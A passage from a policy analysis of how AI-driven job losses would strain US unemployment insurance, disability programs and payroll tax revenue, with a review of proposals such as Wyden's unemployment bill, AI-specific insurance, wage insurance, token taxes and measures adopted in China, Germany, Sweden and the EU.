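The experience with robots is another reason not to use a fixed rate. When employment recovered in places with many robots, disability applications fell. Altindag and colleagues value the savings at about $17,000 per robot for each year of reduced applications, and note that budget studies counting only displacement omit these savings. Office software is unlikely to prevent as many injuries as robots do, but AI combined with robots could do so in warehouses and hospitals.

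Job loss can also make people ill. Dynan and colleagues cite an Austrian study in which plant closures raised spending on antidepressants and sent more men to hospital with mental health problems, although the effects were small. Such illness could add some claims for mental disorders.

For these reasons, 800,000 is a high estimate for a loss of 5 percent of jobs, unless AI also displaces many manual workers. If fewer people received SSDI, the program's budget would be under less strain, but more people would have to rely on savings, relatives or food aid.

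### What happens to tax revenue

Job losses reduce the taxes that pay for these programs. On a $50,000 salary, the worker and employer together pay $7,650 a year in federal payroll taxes, which finance Social Security, SSDI and much of Medicare. If 8 million jobs at that salary disappeared, payroll tax revenue would fall by about $61 billion a year, slightly more than the $58 billion cost of UI.

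States face a similar problem with their UI taxes. After large layoffs, they collect from fewer jobs and have to raise rates on the employers that remain. That makes people more expensive to employ just as software becomes a cheaper alternative. A company with few employees and a large computing bill would pay almost none of the increase.

The federal government could recover part of the loss by taxing the profits from AI, but it taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. Dynan and colleagues estimated the rate on the extra capital income in four steps:

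- New investments that earn just enough to be worth making face a tax rate of about 10 percent.
- Existing assets and unusually high profits face about 28 percent, counting both corporate tax and capital gains tax.
- If half the income came from each source, the average would be 19 percent.
- Tax evasion would lower it to about 15 percent.

By comparison, the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent in tax on all their income. This difference explains why the scenario with lasting job losses reduces federal debt no more than the scenario with new jobs, even though productivity grows faster when the job losses last. If the extra income in the scenario with lasting job losses had gone to both workers and owners in the richest fifth, debt would have fallen by 94 percent of GDP instead of 49 percent.

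While the 52-year-old in the example has his $50,000 job, the federal government collects about $3,700 in income tax and $7,650 in payroll tax, or about $11,350 in total. If software replaces him, his employer saves about $53,800, including its share of the payroll tax. If that whole amount becomes income for American owners of capital, the government collects about $8,100 from them at a 15 percent rate, which is about 70 percent of the tax it loses.

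But the $8,100 goes into the general budget, which gains about $4,400 on net, while Social Security and Medicare lose the $7,650. A boom in profits could therefore improve federal finances overall while weakening the funds that support displaced workers. Congress would have to vote to move money from the general budget to those funds, as it did when it paid for extra UI in the last two recessions.

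Over a longer period, the tax system might have to change more fundamentally. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, study what happens as the share of national income that goes to workers shrinks. In simple terms:

revenue from labor taxes as a share of the economy = average tax rate on labor × labor's share of income

If workers receive 60 percent of income, a 25 percent tax on labor income raises 15 percent of the economy's output. If their share falls to 30 percent, the tax raises 7.5 percent, and the economy has to double in size for the government to collect the same amount. As labor's share approaches zero, so does revenue as a share of output, however high the tax rate.

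Korinek and Lockwood divide the change into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They argue that the government should then rely mainly on taxing consumption, because people who live on capital income still spend it. A constant consumption tax amounts to taxing wages and the wealth people already hold, and it does not discourage saving.

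Taxes on capital have a smaller role in this stage. If investors need a 5 percent return to build a data center, a tax on that 5 percent may stop them. If the center earns 20 percent, the government can tax the other 15 points without changing their decision. In practice, such excess profit is hard to distinguish from a reward for taking risks.

In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of the economy's resources for purposes that never become human consumption, so a consumption tax doesn't reach those resources. Taxing AI capital then becomes the main way to raise money. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 percent. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow.

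It is unclear when either stage would begin. Losing 5 or even 10 percent of jobs would leave most of the workforce employed, so taxes on labor would still raise large sums. But the United States has no national consumption tax to replace the lost revenue if labor taxes no longer raised enough, and most state sales taxes don't cover some digital services.

### The case that the programs would cope

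The job losses in the stress test may never happen. Electricity took decades to change how factories worked, and Barr cites a survey in which most companies that used AI were still experimenting with it. If demand for an occupation falls slowly, older workers can retire and young people can train for something else, so employers lay off fewer people. At the Dutch firms that automated, workers left gradually and most kept their jobs. In the occupations most exposed to AI, hiring has fallen more than layoffs have risen.

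Faster growth would bring in more tax even if workers received a smaller share of income. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports a Yale Budget Lab estimate that federal revenue would be $216 billion higher in 2030 if the economy grew by 3.3 percent a year and labor's share of income fell. That is nearly twice the UI cost of losing 10 percent of jobs in the stress test.

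Congress could then spend some of the money on displaced workers, perhaps as quickly as it expanded benefits in 2020. UI is also more practical than Trade Adjustment Assistance because nobody has to prove what caused a layoff.

These arguments are strongest for the gradual scenario, in which jobs disappear over 20 or 30 years while the economy grows. The main programs can then probably pay for the extra claims, although individual workers may still lose a lot. The arguments are weaker if job losses come quickly or last for many years.

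Revenue might arrive later than the layoffs. Barr describes evidence that manufacturers' productivity falls at first when they adopt new technology and rises only later. The Yale estimate of extra revenue is also only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO expects in 2030. If 8 million people remained out of work, paying each of them $481 a week would cost $200 billion a year, nearly all of that revenue.

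Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, modeled some of these costs. They estimated that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. Effects specific to AI could offset more than half of that reduction, leaving the deficit above 4 percent. These effects include more people on income support, a shift toward lightly taxed capital income, and longer lives that raise spending on Social Security and Medicare.

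The large fall in debt in Dynan and colleagues' scenarios depends even more on what Congress does. In the gradual scenario, debt ends up lower by 39 percent of GDP. Higher revenue accounts for only 2 points of that, while 30 points come from federal programs growing more slowly than the economy, partly because retirees' benefits rise with prices and not with wages. For the scenario with new jobs, the economists also left out the extra aid that people without work would receive. Elmendorf told The Center Square, a news service, that faster growth could improve the budget "if no actions are taken to respond to the disruptions," but that he neither expected nor recommended such inaction.

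CBO itself has been more cautious. Its 2024 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy and the Federal Budget*, describes even the direction of AI's effects on federal revenue and spending as uncertain.

Congress might also respond more slowly than in 2020, when businesses closed within days and the cause was obvious. AI layoffs could build up over several years while profits and output rose, and people would argue about how many of them AI had caused. All nine temporary UI extensions since 1958 responded to a recession, and AI layoffs might occur without one.

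### How far past shocks are a guide

Workers displaced by AI would probably suffer lasting losses of earnings, as factory workers did. Dynan and colleagues describe how telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches. A decade later, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or not working. Their work was more like clerical work than mining, so the pattern is not limited to heavy industry. Dynan and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Braxton and Taska attribute nearly half of the average earnings loss after a layoff to technological change. Workers who lack the skills for the new jobs in their old occupation often move to lower-paid occupations.

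What public programs paid after the rise in Chinese imports is a less reliable guide to broader job loss, because those amounts were estimated by comparing places, and such comparisons cannot show what happens when every place loses jobs at once. Thriving regions could then no longer support the others. But job losses spread across the country would be less likely to ruin a single town's shops, house prices and tax base.

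AI might also eliminate jobs in other regions. Few displaced factory workers moved away even when other regions were hiring, so those losses may matter less than losing the kinds of local jobs that grew after the factories closed, mainly in health care and education.

Dynan and colleagues expect demand for human carers to stay high as the population ages. Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to consider a rapid scenario in which robots can help in any home or factory. Displaced clerks could look for care jobs if that work keeps growing, though usually at lower pay. But if robots can do much of the care work too, unemployment insurance would be supporting people while they look for jobs that may not exist.

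## Proposals for AI job loss, judged by the record

Members of Congress, researchers and AI companies published many plans for AI job loss in 2025 and 2026. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), many recent bills focus on training, which had mixed results under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). The plans differ most on whether to help everyone who loses a job or only people displaced by AI. Congress faced a similar choice in 1973, when President Nixon wanted to replace TAA with better benefits for all unemployed workers. It kept TAA as a separate program.

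### Better benefits for everyone who loses a job

The leading universal plan is a Senate bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, released a draft in October with three other Democrats, including the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer. States would have until January 2028 to meet new minimums for unemployment insurance (UI):

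- Benefits would be available for at least 26 weeks.
- The weekly benefit would be at least 75 percent of the worker's average weekly wage in his best-paid recent quarter, up to the state's cap. Most states now pay half.
- The cap would be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

The table applies these rules to the 52-year-old in the earlier example, who earned $962 a week, and to the software worker, who earned $2,308. The average weekly wage is roughly $1,000 in Mississippi and $1,500 nationally.

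| | State with an average wage of $1,000 | State with an average wage of $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cap allowed | $667 | $1,000 |
| 52-year-old's benefit | $667 (69 percent of his wage) | $721 (75 percent) |
| Software worker's benefit | $667 (29 percent of her wage) | $1,000 (43 percent) |

Mississippi now pays either worker $235 a week. A weekly cap of $667 would nearly triple the most they could each collect in 26 weeks, from $6,110 to about $17,300. The bill would do a lot to fix low caps and short benefits, but the software worker would still lose more than half her pay in both states.

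Under a bill described in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, and the federal government would pay the whole cost of Extended Benefits instead of half. Like the existing triggers, this one can miss job losses because the official unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. In the stress test, many displaced workers would stop looking, so a loss of 5 percent of jobs could leave official unemployment at only about 5.8 percent, too low for displaced workers to get the full 52 weeks.

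The bill would also reach more people. In some states, a 23-year-old who started work in January and lost the job in October can count only two quarters of pay toward eligibility, because the state ignores the most recent one. The bill would let him count three. A separate jobseeker's allowance would support people outside regular UI, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). If it covered graduates who have never had a job, it would help the age group with the clearest losses so far. Without better income records, though, it could have the same fraud problems as the 2020 program for the self-employed.

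People who found part-time work would keep more of their benefits, because states would have to ignore earnings of up to a third of the weekly benefit. If the 52-year-old received $721 a week in benefits and earned $400 a week part time, the state would ignore the first $240 of his earnings and subtract the other $160 from his benefit. He would have $961 a week, almost exactly his old wage.

One part of the bill is only for people displaced by technology and would pay them Transition Wages while they retrained. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support and cites a Roll Call article that describes income support lasting up to two years.

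The bill expands the earlier *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, which Wyden had introduced with Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado and others. According to that bill's summary, the emergency programs of 2020 left the system's underlying problems in place. Some of those problems would remain under the new bill. Its table of contents lists no section on the old state computer systems that delayed payments in 2020, or on the state taxes that pay for regular benefits. It also lists no section on aid to local governments, which would gain only indirectly, when residents spent their larger benefits.

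Health coverage is also missing from the table of contents. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) considers health insurance the main obstacle to any long-term program for unemployed people. Larger UI checks would help people pay premiums but would also keep more people above the Medicaid income limit while the checks lasted.

Blake thought the bill was unlikely to pass a committee that Republicans controlled. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Wyden would have to introduce it again.

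Several research groups want similar changes. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published two days before Wyden's draft, calls for larger and longer benefits, the same eligibility rules everywhere, and better data systems. It would also change employers' incentives, because experience rating gives firms a reason to contest former workers' claims. Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants to upgrade UI and train people for growing fields such as health care and elder care.

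In *Five policy planks*, Equitable Growth argues that uncertainty about the pace of AI job loss does not justify waiting to act. The organization also explains that unemployment insurance (UI) excludes independent contractors because it is funded by payroll taxes on traditional employers, which contractors don't have. Monroe adds that Congress designed UI for temporary losses of income, not for lasting changes in the kinds of work available. Even generous benefits would end while many displaced workers were still earning less than before.

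### Separate insurance for people displaced by AI

A separate program can offer each person more because it covers fewer people. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) argued that Congress should modernize social insurance before mass layoffs begin, since the basic law dates from 1935.

The economist Ioana Marinescu proposes a two-part system in *Resilient by Design*. The first part, AI Adjustment Insurance, would give people displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second part, a Digital Dividend, would be a small cash payment to everyone, financed by a tax on the digital sector. The government could raise the payment if jobs became scarce throughout the economy.

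The insurance would address short benefits and lower pay in the next job, which ordinary unemployment insurance does not. It would do little to cover more workers, because each would have to qualify as displaced by AI. The dividend would reach everyone, including graduates and the waitress whose customers had lost their jobs, but a small payment would replace little of anyone's wages.

Liu Qingfeng, a deputy to China's national legislature and chair of the large AI company iFlytek, proposed AI unemployment insurance at the legislature's annual session in March 2025. He suggested 6 to 12 months of protection for people who lost their jobs to AI. Like TAA, this would give a defined group more time and would need a way to decide who belonged to that group. Deputies submit thousands of suggestions each year, and these do not have the force of law.

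The Economic Policy Institute warns that an AI-only program would be hard to design, especially its eligibility rules, and would depend on Congress to renew it. TAA had both problems before it lapsed.

### Proving that AI caused a layoff

Even with import statistics and company records, TAA investigators often disagreed about what had caused a layoff. They would have less evidence to judge whether AI caused one, because customs offices don't record when a company starts using new software. The company may also lose a big client and borrow at higher rates in the same quarter that it lays off its clerks, which would make it harder to identify the cause.

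The simplest way to find out whether AI caused a layoff is to ask the employer. Since 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if automation was a reason. A press count in early 2026 found that none of the companies that had filed, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked it. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The bill would produce better statistics, but employers' answers would change once money depended on them. Many would blame AI if that brought their former workers extra benefits at no cost to the company, but few would if it raised the company's taxes.

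A program could instead cover everyone who loses a job in an occupation that AI can do. This would be quick to administer, because the state already asks for a claimant's occupation, but it would include many people whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI. In California, highly exposed occupations accounted for 27.8 percent of UI claims before the pandemic and 30.3 percent from 2023 to 2025. Even if AI caused the entire 2.5-point increase, which is doubtful, it would explain only about one in twelve claims from those occupations (2.5 divided by 30.3). The other eleven claimants would get the same extra help, while a truck driver who lost his job for an ordinary reason would not.

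Both methods also miss workers whom AI affects indirectly, such as those at firms that lose business to automated competitors. They also miss graduates whom no company hired, because those graduates were never laid off.

The case for a separate program is stronger if AI layoffs are large, sudden and openly announced, as some were at the six California employers that blamed AI. So far, though, reduced hiring accounts for more of the change than layoffs do, and a test of what caused a layoff can't help people who were never hired.

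### What China and Europe have adopted

China's government has so far relied more on instructions and employment law than on a new benefit. In an August 2025 national plan for spreading AI through the economy, the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to assess the risks to employment and favor uses of AI that create jobs. The government also refunds part of the UI contributions of companies that avoid large layoffs, and in 2025 it raised the maximum refund for smaller firms to 90 percent. Like American experience rating, the refund rewards employers for keeping staff, but it applies whatever the reason for a layoff.

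Chinese labor officials have also ruled on whether AI is a legal reason to dismiss someone. A mapping company in Beijing switched from manual data collection to AI and dismissed a man who did the manual work. It argued that circumstances had changed so much that it could not keep him, which Chinese law accepts as a reason. An arbitration panel ruled that adopting AI was the company's own choice, so the dismissal was illegal and the company owed him compensation. City officials published the case in December 2025 as a model for other cases.

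The ruling avoids part of the problem of proof because the company itself had given AI as the reason. After the ruling, other companies can give a different reason. Compensation from an employer is a one-time payment that depends on the employer's ability to pay, and it does nothing for people who were never hired.

Germany pays people to retrain before they lose their jobs. Since April 2024, its employment agency has offered a training allowance to employees whose jobs are at risk from structural change, including automation. The allowance replaces the take-home pay they lose while training, at the same rates as short-time work benefits. The employer pays for the course, which must last more than 120 hours.

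The allowance requires that at least a fifth of the staff need retraining, or a tenth at firms with fewer than 250 employees, and management must normally agree on a plan with the union or works council. Nobody has to prove that AI threatens a particular person's job, so help can start earlier than it did under TAA. But the employer must have other work for the retrained workers, so an employer that wants a smaller staff has little reason to apply. The allowance also doesn't help people who are already unemployed.

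Sweden offers study support to adults with long work histories, whether or not they still have a job and whatever the cause of any job loss. They can study full time for up to 44 weeks and receive up to 80 percent of their former pay, subject to a ceiling. This solves the problem of reach better than the German allowance does. But when the program opened, the student aid agency received far more applications than it could process, and many people waited months for an answer.

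The European Union created a fund in 2006 for workers who had lost their jobs to globalization, but dropped that cause test in 2021. The fund now covers any restructuring that eliminates at least 200 jobs, including restructuring due to automation. It helps pay for retraining and job searches, but not for ordinary unemployment benefits. Officials can check the number of jobs lost instead of arguing about the cause. However, the 200-job minimum would exclude most of the workers at the Dutch firms that automated, because they left a few at a time.

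### Wage insurance and benefits run by unions

Longer benefits stop when a worker takes a job, even if the job pays much less than the old one. In 2001 the economists Robert Litan and Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance for displaced workers, whatever the reason for their layoff. It would pay half the gap between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 a year, for two years from the date of the layoff, so people who found work sooner would collect for longer. If the 52-year-old took a $30,000 job after six months, he would receive $15,000 over the next year and a half, about a sixth of the $90,000 he could expect to lose in a decade.

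Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by Brookings in autumn 2026, sets out a new plan for dealing with disruption from AI. Whether this kind of insurance is affordable depends on how many people claim it and how their pay changes. As a rough guide, wage insurance under TAA cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration. At that rate, covering the roughly 1.1 million Americans who lose a long-held job each year would cost about $3.4 billion annually. If AI displaced 8 million people, covering them would cost about $25 billion, less than half the cost of their regular UI in the stress test.

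Those figures could be too low, because they come from a program that covered only workers over 50 and capped total benefits at $10,000. Still, TAA's wage insurance appears to have paid for itself. It could also reach well-paid workers better than UI does if Congress removed the $50,000 limit on pay in the new job, but it offers nothing to people who don't find one.

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run jobless benefits and retraining. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, the former Labor Department official quoted earlier on who applies for UI, argues that this would rebuild both the labor movement and support for unemployed workers. Unions in Sweden, Denmark and Finland already have close ties to the funds that pay unemployment benefits there.

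The plan's main strength is that it could help more people get UI. Most unemployed people never apply, often because they think they are ineligible. A union could tell them if they were wrong and help them file. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and few of those members write software or work in private offices, so unions would have to open offices and hire staff in fields where they have little presence. Help with claims also would not raise a state's benefit cap or make benefits last longer. Many Republicans would oppose a plan openly meant to strengthen unions.

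### Taxing AI to pay for it

Payroll taxes bring in less when jobs disappear, so several plans would tax the AI industry instead. Wyden's companion bill would end several tax breaks for data center operators and put an excise tax on them to fund help for workers. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would tax large technology companies to finance an AI Horizon Fund. Supporters quoted in his *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say the money would go to job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net.

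These taxes would keep raising money as AI use grew, even if employment fell, but they do not follow job losses closely. A data center may stream films or serve customers abroad, and software that runs in another country can replace an American clerk. Local governments would benefit only if Congress sent them some of the money. The statements for Kelly's bill mention support for communities, which TAA tried for a few years on a tiny budget.

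Another bill would tax AI tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The spending would create jobs if companies stopped offering enough of them, a possibility most of the other plans don't address. Edwards similarly suggests letting unemployed people choose public work, such as an expanded AmeriCorps, instead of benefits. Public jobs could also restore some services that local governments cut after losing factories, but many of these jobs would be hard for the 55-year-old clerk with arthritis in her knees.

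In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a list of ideas from outside economists, including a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for AI, taxes on computing or tokens, and public investment funds that would own shares in AI companies. In June 2026 it published its own framework, which ties its policies mainly to the unemployment rate. Anthropic argues in the framework that the central problem is ensuring that the gains from AI are widely shared, not stimulating growth.

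Anthropic has a financial interest in this debate. Taxes on tokens would reduce its profits, so it has some reason to be cautious about them. But compensation for displaced workers, unlike limits on how employers use AI, would let it keep selling the systems that displace them. Congress should not rely on the company's data to decide when aid begins, though this interest is no reason to reject its proposals.

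### Objections to doing more

Former senator Phil Gramm and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute oppose both universal and AI-only plans. They argue that earlier programs did little for displaced workers and raised costs for everyone else, and that such programs could now leave millions of people idle.

Cost is a serious problem for the Wyden bill. The stress test put the cost of regular UI at $58 billion if 5 percent of jobs were lost and benefits replaced half of pay. At 75 percent of pay, it would be $87 billion, about $12 billion more than all the state accounts held at the start of 2026. If every claimant also drew benefits for 52 weeks, the total would be $174 billion. Caps in low-wage states would reduce these amounts somewhat, and many people would find work sooner. The federal government would also pay for the extended weeks. Even so, states would have to raise UI taxes on the employers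 that still had workers to pay for the new minimums.

Higher benefits also weaken the incentive to take a lower-paid job. At $721 a week, the 52-year-old would get more from UI than from a full-time job at $30,000 a year, which pays $577 a week. Solon and Gramm are right that this could keep some people out of work longer. The early cutoffs of 2021 suggest that the effect is limited, since only about one in eight of the people who lost benefits found work as a result. Wage insurance would reduce the problem. If it covered half the gap between the old and new wages, the $30,000 job would bring in $40,000 a year, or $769 a week, which is more than the UI benefit.

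Past programs were only a partial failure. The wage insurance in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) got older workers back to work sooner.

Critics of federal control also object that the Wyden bill would use the federal payroll tax to enforce minimums for UI benefits, which states now set themselves. The tax is 6 percent of the first $7,000 of a worker's pay, or $420 a year. Employers pay only $42 if their state's UI law meets federal standards, because they get a credit for the rest. If a state refused the new minimums, its employers could lose that credit and owe another $378 per worker.

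Supporters can answer that states have used their freedom over benefits to cut them, as several did after the Great Recession. But the critics are right that Congress would set the benefits while employers in each state paid for most of them. Congress could pay for the increase itself, as it did with the weekly supplements of 2009 and 2020.
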